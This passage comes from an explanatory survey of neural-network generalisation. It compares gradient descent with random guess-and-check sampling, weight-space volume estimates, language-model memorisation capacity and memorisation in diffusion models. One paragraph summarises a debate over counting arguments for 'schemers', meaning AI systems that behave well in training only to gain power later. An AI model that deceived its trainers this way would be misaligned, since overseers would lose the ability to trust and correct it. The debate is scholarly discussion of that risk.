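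Adding layers consistently made guess and check worse and made SGD worse or left it unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. This inference is less secure, because two methods can get worse for different reasons. On the easy task of telling 0 from 7, SGD could also make up for the extra depth, unlike guess and check. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and they expect the effect to reverse with enough data.

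The finding about width contradicts Chiang and colleagues, who reported that random solutions improve in wider networks. Peleg and Hein trace that result to the normalised loss. Chiang and colleagues measured the size of a layer by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A layer that passes k signals on unchanged has k weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its size is √k, which is 2 for 4 signals and 10 for 100. Dividing by the size makes the wider network's scores five times smaller than the narrower one's, although both layers do the same thing. A wide network then has to separate the classes more clearly than a narrow one to land in the same bin, so the wide networks in each bin are an unusually good selection.

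When Peleg and Hein instead divided the scores by the network's greatest measured sensitivity to its input, the trend reversed, and accuracy within a bin fell as width increased. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which does not depend on either normalisation.

SGD can also miss solutions in narrow networks that generalise well. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and generalised well. The same weights also fit any small subset of those images, but SGD found weights that generalised less well when it trained on only a small subset.

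### Filling in a matrix

Experiments can cover only a few widths and depths. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) instead proved what happens to guess and check as a model grows. They used matrix factorisation, a simple stand-in for a neural network.

The task is to recover a hidden table of numbers, or matrix, from a limited set of measurements. In the simplest case, each measurement reveals one entry. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 at the start of its second row. The last entry could be anything unless the matrix has some regularity. The usual assumption is that the matrix has low rank. In the simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, every entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. If the example matrix has rank one, its second row is three times the first, so the missing entry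 must be 6.

The model represents the table as a product of two or more matrices of adjustable weights. With two matrices, each entry is

entry in row i, column j = aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ + … + aᵢₖbₖⱼ

where the a's and b's are the weights and k is the width. The number of matrices is the depth. Fitting means matching the measurements, and generalising means getting the rest of the table right.

A model of width 1 can only produce rank-one matrices, so any draw that fits the example's three known entries gives 6 for the fourth. With a large width, each entry is a sum of many random products, so by the central limit theorem the entries behave like independent samples from a bell curve, even when they share a row or column. Keeping only the draws that match the three known entries then gives no information about the fourth, which is as likely to be −6 as 6. Guess and check gets worse as width grows,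 until it predicts the missing entries no better than a draw that ignores the data.

This argument requires the weights to be independent and average zero, and the table to stay the same size while the model widens. Alexander and colleagues extend it to models with a non-linear function between the matrices, where it works if the function's outputs also average zero. Otherwise, entries in the same row would remain linked.

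Gradient descent does not deteriorate in this way if the hidden matrix has low rank and training starts from small weights. As in Chatterjee and Zielinski's model with pairs of weights, patterns that have already grown grow faster. The strongest pattern in the measurements therefore outgrows the others, which stay near zero, and the learned matrix stays close to low rank however wide the model is. Guess and check is thus provably worse than gradient descent in the case Alexander and colleagues study.

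Depth has the opposite effect on guess and check. Each random matrix in a product stretches some directions more than others, and the differences multiply. If each matrix stretches one direction 1.5 times as much as the next on average, a product of 20 stretches it about 3,300 times as much. A long product of random matrices is therefore nearly rank one even before it is checked against the data. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, and there are enough measurements to tell one such matrix from another, a draw that fits the measurements will be close to the hidden matrix. The bias towards rank one helps because the hidden matrix has rank one, and it would hurt if the hidden matrix had a higher rank.

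Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements showed the same contrast between width and depth. A rank-one matrix of this size has only nine free parameters, so 15 suitable measurements can determine it, although they leave ten of an arbitrary matrix's 25 dimensions unknown.

In Peleg and Hein's image networks, width made little difference to guess and check and depth harmed it, whereas in matrix factorisation width harms it and depth helps. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this contrast. In matrix factorisation, the row and column labels are arbitrary, so nothing makes two entries of a very wide random product resemble each other. A wide random image network still tends to give similar pictures similar scores, so a network that fits one picture of a 7 is more likely to fit another. The benefit of depth in matrix factorisation depends on the hidden matrix having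 rank one, and handwritten digits need not suit deep random networks in the same way. Neither study therefore gives a general rule about width or depth.

### Beyond a few dozen images

Guess and check would take too long to be useful at ordinary scale, even if the volume hypothesis is correct. Suppose the random solutions averaged 99% test accuracy at every training set size from one image to CIFAR-10's 50,000. The share of draws that fit all 50,000 images would then be about 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²¹⁸. A machine that checked a billion billion draws every second would check about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year. At that accuracy, a machine ten times as fast could fit only about 230 more images in the same time.

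Local search without gradients can handle far more data. *RSO* (2020) trained convolutional networks of six to ten layers by trying random changes to the weights and keeping those that reduced the loss. The networks reached 99.1% accuracy on MNIST and 81.8% on CIFAR-10. Good generalisation evidently doesn't require calculating a gradient, but this kind of search may have the same bias as gradient descent towards patterns shared by many examples.

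The useful bias may belong to gradual downhill search in general, with gradient descent as its fastest form. That would explain why well-initialised SGD beats guess and check, while pattern search and random greedy search did about as well as SGD in Chiang and colleagues' tests. To test this, researchers would have to run all the methods on the same images, with good initial weights for each, and let the local searches continue after they fit the training set, as SGD does.

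Theory can reach larger networks, but only with loose guarantees. Madhow and Wang prove theirs for random draws in a network of width W and depth D, when a smaller one of width w and depth d could explain the same data. The small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, since many different groups of units can do its work while the others have little effect on the output. These copies take up so much of the space that, with enough data, they outweigh the solutions that generalise badly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error rate for n training examples is at most about

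w × d × W × D ÷ n

If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000. This is far below the network's roughly 9 million weights, but it is six times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, so the theorem would guarantee nothing for that dataset. When a fixed share ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound for suitably deep networks is about W × ε, so at a width of 1,000 it is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. Actual random solutions might generalise much better than these bounds guarantee, but nobody can sample them to check.

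Researchers therefore have to estimate indirectly how much of weight space generalises at larger scales. Some of these estimates favour the volume hypothesis, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) suggests that they conflict with Peleg and Hein's results because the training sets differ in size.

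## How much of weight space generalises

Several groups have estimated how well random solutions generalise on training sets too large for guess and check. Some found that SGD and random sampling agree almost perfectly, some found a clear advantage for SGD, and others found a clear advantage for random sampling.

### The probability of a set of answers

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) asked whether SGD reaches each solution about as often as random sampling would. In their main experiment, they trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on a set of 100 test images, however different their weights. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible sets of answers.

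To estimate how likely SGD is to reach each function, the researchers trained the network a million times, each time from new random weights. They stopped each run after the first epoch with 100% training accuracy and counted how often each set of answers came up.

To estimate how likely random weights are to express each function, Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which describes random networks with infinitely wide layers. In such a network, an image's score is the sum of infinitely many tiny random contributions, so it follows a bell curve over random draws of the weights. The architecture determines how strongly the scores of any two images are correlated. Suppose scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a test image's score has a correlation of 0.9 with the score of the only training image. Among random networks that give the training image a score of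 +1, the test image's score averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so it is positive in 98% of them. With a correlation of 0.5, it is positive in 72%. The same calculation works with 10,000 training images, and they used it to draw a million sets of test answers.

The two methods agreed closely. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random networks. A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and their probabilities under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten. That is a small difference when the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws.

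Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for an LSTM on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. They conclude that networks generalise mainly because random weights already favour functions that generalise, and that SGD makes only a secondary difference. This difference can still matter in practice. When they trained the digit network with Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

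The Gaussian process approximation is exact only for infinitely wide layers. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to stay close to that limit, but Pakman and colleagues object that the approximation does not directly apply to practical networks of finite width.

The calculation also differs from guess and check in which random networks it accepts. In the main experiment, it accepted networks whose scores on the training images were close to +1 or −1, the same targets that SGD was given. Guess and check accepts any score with the right sign. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, requiring only the right sign would reduce the 98% to 86%. Peleg and Hein attributed much of SGD's advantage to the way it pushes the boundary between classes away from the training images. Requiring the random networks to score close to +1 or −1 may hide that advantage. When Mingard and colleagues required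 only the right sign, the correlation was still strong but less exact, possibly because this version needs a further approximation.

Trained networks and randomly sampled ones agreed much less when 20% of the training labels were random. Test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the sampled ones. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues suggest that random sampling predicts the result of training only if some functions fill vastly more of weight space than others, so that the optimiser's own tendencies hardly matter. Label noise reduces these differences. In this experiment, the optimiser's tendencies evidently made generalisation worse.

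### Why some functions fill more space

Random weights produce simple functions more often than complicated ones. A theorem about very general maps from inputs to outputs sets an upper limit on each function's probability, and the limit roughly halves with every extra bit in the function's shortest description. On MNIST, the more probable functions were also simpler by the measure that Arpit and colleagues introduced, with fewer test images close to a boundary between classes, and they made fewer mistakes.

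A bias towards simplicity is not guaranteed, because a network could give every function the same tiny probability and still stay within the limit. Deep networks with certain activation functions and large random weights come close to this. The bias also helps only if the true pattern is simple. This seems true of handwritten digits, since MNIST images have 784 pixels each but, by one estimate, vary in only about 15 independent ways.

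A function can fill a minute share of weight space and still be learnable. Suppose random weights produce the true rule with probability p. Guess and check then tries at most about 1/p different functions before it stops. As Pakman and colleagues explain, the number of examples needed to rule out the functions that generalise badly grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the standard formula shows that about 4,700 examples are enough to keep the error rate below 5% with 99% confidence. The resulting function would therefore generalise, although the search would take impossibly long.

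The counting argument counts functions without measuring how much of weight space each one fills. Functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere vastly outnumber those that generalise. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers in the digit experiment, more than half have between 47 and 53 mistakes and only about 1 in 10²⁵ has three or fewer. If training picked every function with equal probability, the network would almost always perform at about chance. In their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used this flaw against the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training only to gain power later, because more possible goals lead to scheming than to real cooperation. They replied that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks always overfit. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher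 who defends a counting argument for scheming, answered that they had rebutted a simplistic version and not his own. In his view, counting functions does not give a well-defined probability, and a proper count has to favour simpler programs, which would also predict generalisation. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, agreed that they had refuted a common version but thought that one based on compression survives. Measurements on image classifiers support the objection to counting functions, but they don't show how much of weight space schemers would fill.

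### The volume around a single solution

Another approach starts from trained networks and measures how far their weights can move before the fit breaks down. Huang and colleagues did this in 2019 for their house-number classifiers, which they had trained with and without the poison term that rewards mistakes on extra images. They defined the basin of a solution as the nearby weights with a training loss below 0.1. From each solution they moved in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss reached 0.1. For a network with n weights, the volume is

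V = (volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions) × (average of rⁿ)

The basins of the good solutions were at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as large as those of the bad ones. A small difference in width is enough to produce a ratio this large, as in Badger's later argument about basins. The ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 had 269,722 weights, and in that many dimensions a basin that is 9% wider in every direction has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume.

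Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the class boundary lies from the training points. A small change in the weights shifts the boundary slightly. If the boundary is far from every training point, the network still fits them all, but if it winds closely around individual points, some will end up on the wrong side. To test this, they placed red and blue points on rings that a circle could separate. When the rings were far apart, training consistently produced the circle. When they moved the inner rings close together, leaving the circle only a narrow gap, training instead produced boundaries that picked out red points individually and curved away from the more numerous blue ones. A preference for wide gaps can therefore lead training away from the simplest rule.

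The volume estimates are rough. In 269,722 dimensions, a direction that is 1% longer than another counts about 10¹¹⁶⁶ times as much in the average, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the longest of the 3,000 distances. The method also covers only points that a straight line from the solution can reach without leaving the region being measured. And the true volume can be infinite, because many networks give the same answers when one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink in proportion. Huang and colleagues scaled their sharpness plots to allow for this, but they still ask how volume should be defined.

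### Large basins that generalise badly

Fan and colleagues used the same method in 2025 to compare solutions trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. A fully connected network trained on 60 MNIST images reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images. When the researchers calculated the loss on those 60 images alone, the second network had the smaller basin, so larger basins do not always generalise better. They found the same pattern with CIFAR-10 and with images of house numbers and clothing.

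This complicates the comparison with poisoned networks, which had also fitted more examples than the normally trained networks. Their small basins may not be due to poor generalisation alone. However, Fan and colleagues found that a small amount of wrongly labelled data shrinks the basin much more than the same amount of correct data. Most solutions with small basins therefore probably generalise badly, but the solutions that generalise best also have small basins.

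Adding training data shrinks nearly all basins, but some shrink more than others. A network trained on 60 images soon gets some of the new ones wrong, and its basin disappears. One trained on all 60,000 already fits the added images, so its basin shrinks less and eventually becomes the largest. On MNIST, the longest distance from a solution to the edge of its basin fell roughly in proportion to the size of the training set raised to the power −0.18, so a set 1,000 times as large reduces the distance by a factor of about 3.5. Fan and colleagues conclude that gradient descent tends to find solutions with large basins for the data it is given, and that adding data changes which solutions those are. On this view, basin volume explains both why networks generalise and why they generalise less well from small datasets.

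On the spiral problem and on addition modulo 97, solutions trained on larger datasets sometimes had smaller basins than solutions trained on still more data. The differences were small, similar to those between repeated runs. Fan and colleagues also point out that many small basins can together fill more space than a few large ones. This possibility affects all comparisons of single solutions, including those that favour the volume hypothesis.

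In modular addition, the basin also shrank steadily as the network moved from memorising to generalising. By contrast, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a conference abstract, reports that generalising solutions usually fill more of weight space and that gradient-based training gets stuck in memorising ones, like a liquid that cools too fast to form a crystal. Both results could be right, because the first concerns the region around a single solution and the second concerns the total volume of all solutions that perform equally well.

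### Measuring the total volume

One can avoid the problem of many small basins by estimating the total volume of weight space at each level of test accuracy. Physicists similarly count the states of a material at each energy and call the logarithm of that count the entropy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the idea to a small network and a spiral dataset. Badly overfitted weights existed but filled too little space to be a likely result of training.

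Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to several tasks. They used methods from molecular simulation, treating the network's weights like the positions of atoms, to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. The published version (2026) covers four tasks and reports that at low training loss, the states with the most volume generally did better than the networks SGD found. This would make SGD slightly worse than a random choice among weights with the same loss. The advantage of the high-volume states was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

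Peleg and Hein had found the opposite, that SGD did much better than guess and check. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the guess and check experiments had at most 32 training images, whereas Yang and colleagues had used larger training sets. Pakman's group therefore measured the total volume for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, drawn equally from the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

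Every weight was restricted to +1 or −1 so that the possible settings could be counted. The base network had one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, with 75,958 weights. A deeper network had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider one had 151,862 weights. Even the base network has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings, or about 10²²⁸⁶⁶, which is too many to check.

Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that gradually learns how common each kind of network is. Let g be the current estimate of how many settings have a given training and test accuracy. All the estimates start at 1, and the walk repeats these steps:

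1. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine.
2. Measure the training and test accuracy of the changed network.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old accuracies) ÷ g(new accuracies), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, go back to the old network.
4. Multiply the estimate g for the network's present accuracies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and count one visit to them.
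5. Once the visits are spread almost evenly over all the accuracies, replace f with its square root and reset the visit counts.

Suppose 1,000 settings have 70% test accuracy and 10 have 90%. An ordinary random walk would spend only about 1% of its time at 90%. With this method, each visit to the common group raises g, the estimate of its size, which makes the walk less likely to enter that group again. The walk visits both groups equally often only when the estimate for the common group is about 100 times that for the rare one, which is the true ratio. Large values of f give a quick, crude estimate, and smaller ones refine it. The researchers repeatedly took the square root of f, which halves its logarithm, and stopped after 17 halvings.

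Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally exchanged networks. The researchers considered only networks with at most five training mistakes and test accuracies within a range about ten percentage points wide. The longest run still took 645 hours, almost four weeks, with nearly a billion steps in each walk.

Among the networks that fitted every training image, the estimated number of networks peaked sharply at one test accuracy. Guess and check would nearly always end close to that peak, so the peak is roughly the test accuracy of a typical random solution. For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained the same networks with a gradient method suited to weights of +1 and −1, using either the full training set at each step or small batches. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and leads in percentage points. Each cell lists the results for 30, 300 and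 600 training images.

| Data and network | Typical random solution | Lead of full-batch training | Lead of small-batch training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 66.6 / 75.0 | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 | 27.4 / 11.7 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 70.5 / 72.9 | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 | 16.7 / 6.5 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 68.7 / 77.1 | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 | 27.1 / 14.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 62.1 / 67.3 | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 | 24.6 / 7.3 / 8.4 |
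| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 61.5 / 65.6 | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 | 17.5 / 6.1 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 62.0 / 68.1 | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 | 25.6 / 14.9 / 11.7 |

Typical random solutions had accuracy well above the 10% expected by chance even with three images per class, and reached between 66% and 77% with 600 images. Most weights that fit these images therefore do more than memorise them. Gradient training still did better in every case. Full-batch training had a higher average accuracy than small-batch training in 16 of 18 comparisons, so the randomness of SGD cannot explain gradient training's lead.

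All 12 leads were smaller with 600 images than with 30. Most of the drop came between 30 and 300 images, and four leads grew again between 300 and 600. Several of these changes are no larger than the variation between training runs, which was often around five points.

Measuring the lead in percentage points also makes it more likely to appear to shrink with more data, because there is less room for a lead when both accuracies are high. In the base network on MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch training with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the advantage of gradient descent grew when measured by the ratio of mistakes. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the advantage shrank by either measure.

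The peaks also became narrower as the training set grew, so random solutions differed less from each other in test accuracy. A network 10 points above a narrow peak can be rarer than one 30 points above a broad peak. So the networks that gradient training found may have remained very unusual among those that fit the data, even as their lead in accuracy shrank. The estimates cover too small a range of accuracies to show how unusual these networks were.

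### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Pakman and colleagues think the advantage of gradient descent over random solutions depends on the amount of data. When there is little data, many different solutions fit and gradient descent finds unusually good ones, but as the data increases, the typical random solution gets closer to what gradient descent achieves, as Yang and colleagues reported. The results of Mingard and colleagues fit this account. Their random and trained networks differed by less than a third of a percentage point with 10,000 digits, and the two sets of probabilities agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

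The amount of data may not be the whole explanation, though. In Pakman and colleagues' measurements, gradient training's lead shrank, but it was still there in every comparison that used 600 images. Yang and colleagues had reported random solutions doing better, but Pakman and colleagues did not reach a size at which that happened.

The studies also select random solutions differently. Yang and colleagues compared weights with a similarly low training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues, like Peleg and Hein, accepted any weights that classified the training images correctly. Comparing solutions at equal training loss, or at equal normalised loss as Chiang and colleagues did, can hide any benefit SGD gets from reducing the loss further after it classifies every training image correctly.

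Findings on network width also differ. Pakman and colleagues found that random solutions did slightly better in the wider network in five of six comparisons, while Peleg and Hein found almost no effect of width. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular networks and datasets. They also warn that networks with only two possible values per weight differ from ordinary ones, and that their results concern moderate sizes, not modern large-scale training.

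## The same comparison in language models and image generators

Most of the networks discussed so far classify small images or fill in arithmetic tables, and many are large enough to store their whole training set. Large language models usually train on far more text than their weights can hold, so they could not memorise all of it even if training favoured memorising. Diffusion models, which generate images, can only reproduce their training images if they fit them perfectly. So the question of why training ends at one perfect fit rather than another changes for both kinds of model.

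### Measuring memorisation in bits

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A common test of memorisation is whether the model can complete a passage from its training text. This test can mislead, because a model can complete "2 + 3 =" correctly without having seen that sum. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much a model helps to compress its training text.

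If a model assigns probability p to a text, a standard compression method can store the text in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about 10 bits. Morris and colleagues compared the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If the reference model needs 200 bits for a sentence and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits about the sentence. If the trained model needs more than 200, the measured memorisation is zero.

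Random sequences contain no general knowledge to learn, so every bit saved comes from memorising. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers trained transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million weights for a million updates, using Adam. The networks memorised small sets completely. On larger sets, the number of stored bits levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. A network with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

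Morris and colleagues point out that these figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most information. When training stopped, one network had stored about 45% fewer bits on the largest set than on smaller ones. The estimates also vary between setups. Song and Ye's estimate was only 0.785 bits per weight, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2.

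Measured capacity can be zero. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied the same measure to adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original language model stays unchanged. Training an adapter for one model on the largest set of random sequences reduced the bits needed to encode an unseen random sequence from 1,068 to about 840. The model had started out worse than uniform guessing, presumably because it had been trained on real language. After 16,000 updates, every training sequence still needed at least 704 bits, so the measure counted nothing as memorised. Measured capacity therefore depends on the starting weights and training time as well as the size of the network.

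### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with passages of web text, after removing duplicates. Models trained on small sets mostly memorised them. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the information exceeded it. Statisticians call this pattern double descent. One explanation they offer is that once a model can no longer store passages separately, it has to save space by learning what they have in common.

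This explanation is about capacity and the amount of data, and would apply to any training method that keeps lowering the loss. The paper's abstract describes the change as the start of "grokking", but the change appears across models trained on different amounts of text, not during a single run as in the arithmetic tasks.

Large language models are well past this point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. Limited capacity is enough to explain why such a model does not memorise its entire training set.

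A language model could still memorise selected passages. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) notes that memorisation increases with a model's size and with how often a passage appears in its training text. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the space for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of weights, because general knowledge takes up much of the capacity and regularisation limits memorisation.

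A model can also reproduce training text because it generalises. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate on training passages fell until it almost matched the rate on new passages. Morris and colleagues conclude that the remaining successes were due to generalisation, at least for text without duplicates.

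However, networks can generalise even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. Song and Ye trained transformers on half of the table for division modulo a prime number. They measured how long each took to reach 99% accuracy on the other half, and how long it took to fit random labels containing as much information. Some networks generalised without first memorising the training half, although their estimated capacities were well above what memorising it required. These networks took less time to generalise than to fit the random labels.

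Larger networks memorised and generalised faster, but the time to memorise fell more steeply. The size at which the two times crossed roughly predicted when networks would begin to memorise first, although the prediction was consistently off. From results for primes up to 139, Song and Ye predicted that no network would reliably memorise first for primes above about 168. For 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried memorised first in all ten runs. Extra capacity can therefore change which solution comes first by making memorising faster. The experiments mainly compared network sizes, not optimisers.

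*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* reports that models trained on random sequences need to see a new random sequence fewer times to memorise it, and that large models could memorise a sequence after seeing it once. Badger's epoch counts for forced memorisation came from small networks with random initial weights, so they may be a poor guide to how slowly a large, already trained model would memorise.

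### Shared gradients in language models

The idea of coherent gradients, that updates are largest where many examples agree, also applies to text. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* (2026), Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues proposed it as a mechanism for generalisation in large language models. They argue that gradients shared between examples lead to shared solutions, which inherently generalise. They tested this by studying how circuits emerge during training, and report that the hypothesis can explain the process.

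This is the most direct claim about gradient descent among the recent work on language models, and it resembles Pope's hypothesis about grokking. Even if the claim is right, other methods might find the same circuits.

Gradients can also cancel each other. Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish (2024), in *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation*, found that gradients reliably opposed each other completely when smaller language models reached saturation, the point at which they stop improving.

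Large models can lose a generalising behaviour after learning it. The post *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tracked OLMo3 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, through training. On one test, accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. On this and other tests, models switched suddenly between generalising and following memorised or superficial patterns.

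A single gradient step did not cause such a switch, even at a large learning rate. Averaging the weights from several points in training reduced the problem but did not remove it. The post concludes that standard optimisation dynamics do not explain the switching. Each test probably makes up a tiny part of what the training loss measures, so gradient descent may only weakly favour one behaviour over the other.

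*What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* studies pretrained language models as they are trained further on worked mathematics problems. It distinguishes reaching the right final answer from copying the exact reasoning steps of a training solution. A model's accuracy on the training problems before it started copying their solutions predicted its accuracy on new problems well. Its final training accuracy would be less informative, since a model can reach it by copying.

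### Why a perfect image generator only makes copies

A diffusion model is trained on images with random noise added, in amounts ranging from slight to overwhelming. It learns to predict the noise in each image. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise it predicts.

If the training set contains a single photograph, the network minimises its loss by treating every difference between any noisy picture it receives and that photograph as noise. Removing the noise always produces the same photograph. With many photographs, the best prediction at low noise levels is usually the difference from the nearest one. The function with the lowest possible training loss therefore generates only copies, unless the number of training images grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

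At ordinary dataset sizes, a diffusion model can generate new images only if its training stops short of that minimum or something keeps the network from reaching it.

### Good images first, copies later

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when good images and copies of training images first appear during training. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of faces, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels, using SGD with momentum and no data augmentation. They generated 10,000 images at each of 40 points in each run. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

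In networks with 4 million weights, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 updates, regardless of the number of training photographs. Copying began after about 300 updates per photograph, or about 307,000 updates for 1,024 photographs. In one run with 1,024 photographs, none of the generated images were copies after 190,000 updates, but 47.2% were after 1.62 million. At that rate of 300 updates per photograph, copying should begin at around 10 million updates for 32,768 photographs, and training and test loss were still close together after 11 million.

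The two times are equal at about 330 photographs, by the same figures. The network starts copying before its images are good if it has fewer photographs than that, but with more it produces good new images for a period that gets longer as the training set grows. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis by one of the researchers who studied the same effect independently, also reports that diffusion models generalise before they memorise.

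Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether the delay only reflects how often the network sees each photograph. With batches of 512, 300 updates per photograph amount to showing each one about 154,000 times, whatever the size of the training set. They therefore used every photograph in every update, for sets of between 128 and 512. Copying still began later in proportion to the number of photographs, so the network needed to see each photograph more times when the set was larger. Attri and Guth's classifiers needed to see each image fewer times on larger sets, but the tasks are very different, because a classifier only has to label an image correctly, not reproduce it.

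Bonnaire and colleagues explain the two times with a simplified network, whose first layer stays random and whose training data are random numbers. As in the kernel account of fitting speed, directions with large eigenvalues are learned first. For a network with p hidden units, inputs of d numbers and n training examples, the time to learn a direction with eigenvalue λ is roughly

time = (p ÷ d) ÷ λ

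The directions that improve generation have eigenvalues of about p/d, so the time needed to learn them does not depend on n. Those that fit individual examples have eigenvalues of about p/n, so learning them takes a time of about n/d. If d is 100 and p is 100,000, for example, the useful directions take a time of about 1, while the memorising ones take about 10 with 1,000 examples and about 100 with 10,000. This approximation ignores constant factors and assumes that p is much larger than n, and n much larger than d. If n exceeds p, the simplified network lacks the capacity to memorise its training set.

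In the experiments on faces, doubling the width of the network halved both the number of updates it took to produce good images and the number it took to start copying training photographs. The period between the two is therefore shorter in a wider network, but the number of training photographs needed for this period to appear stays about the same. The networks had only 1 to 16 million weights, so this may not hold for much larger ones.

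### Which part is due to the optimiser?

The order of the two phases is evidence of a bias in the path gradient descent takes, not in where it ends. As in Montanari and Urbani's two-layer networks, whether the model generalises depends on when training stops.

The full-batch runs show that batch noise is not necessary for the delay here either. In a separate experiment on artificial data, training with Adam went through the same phases in far fewer updates. Bonnaire and colleagues conclude that the two phases are a basic property of the loss landscape, although they tested only gradient methods.

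*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) distinguishes early stopping from two other explanations. The first is that a large learning rate can prevent memorisation even in long runs, because gradient descent with big steps cannot settle in a very sharp minimum. This is an effect of the optimiser on which solution training ends at. The second explanation concerns the loss. If realistic images occupy only a small region of all possible pixel values, learning where that region lies is easier than learning how images are distributed within it, so a model may learn what realistic images look like before it learns which ones were in the training set.

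Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies showing that two large, widely used image generators, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, can still reproduce some of their training images. The delay before copying also varies between training examples, which an average hides. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) trained models on artificial data built from a hierarchy of rules. The models first learned to produce new examples that obeyed the rules, and later began to copy training examples.

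The models copied typical examples earlier than rare ones, even though each example occurred only once in the training set. They also memorised parts of examples before whole ones, especially parts produced by the most common rules. Coherent gradients may explain this, because many examples contribute to learning a common part. If so, the same bias towards shared patterns that helps a model generalise also determines which examples it copies first.

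### When memorising is part of the task

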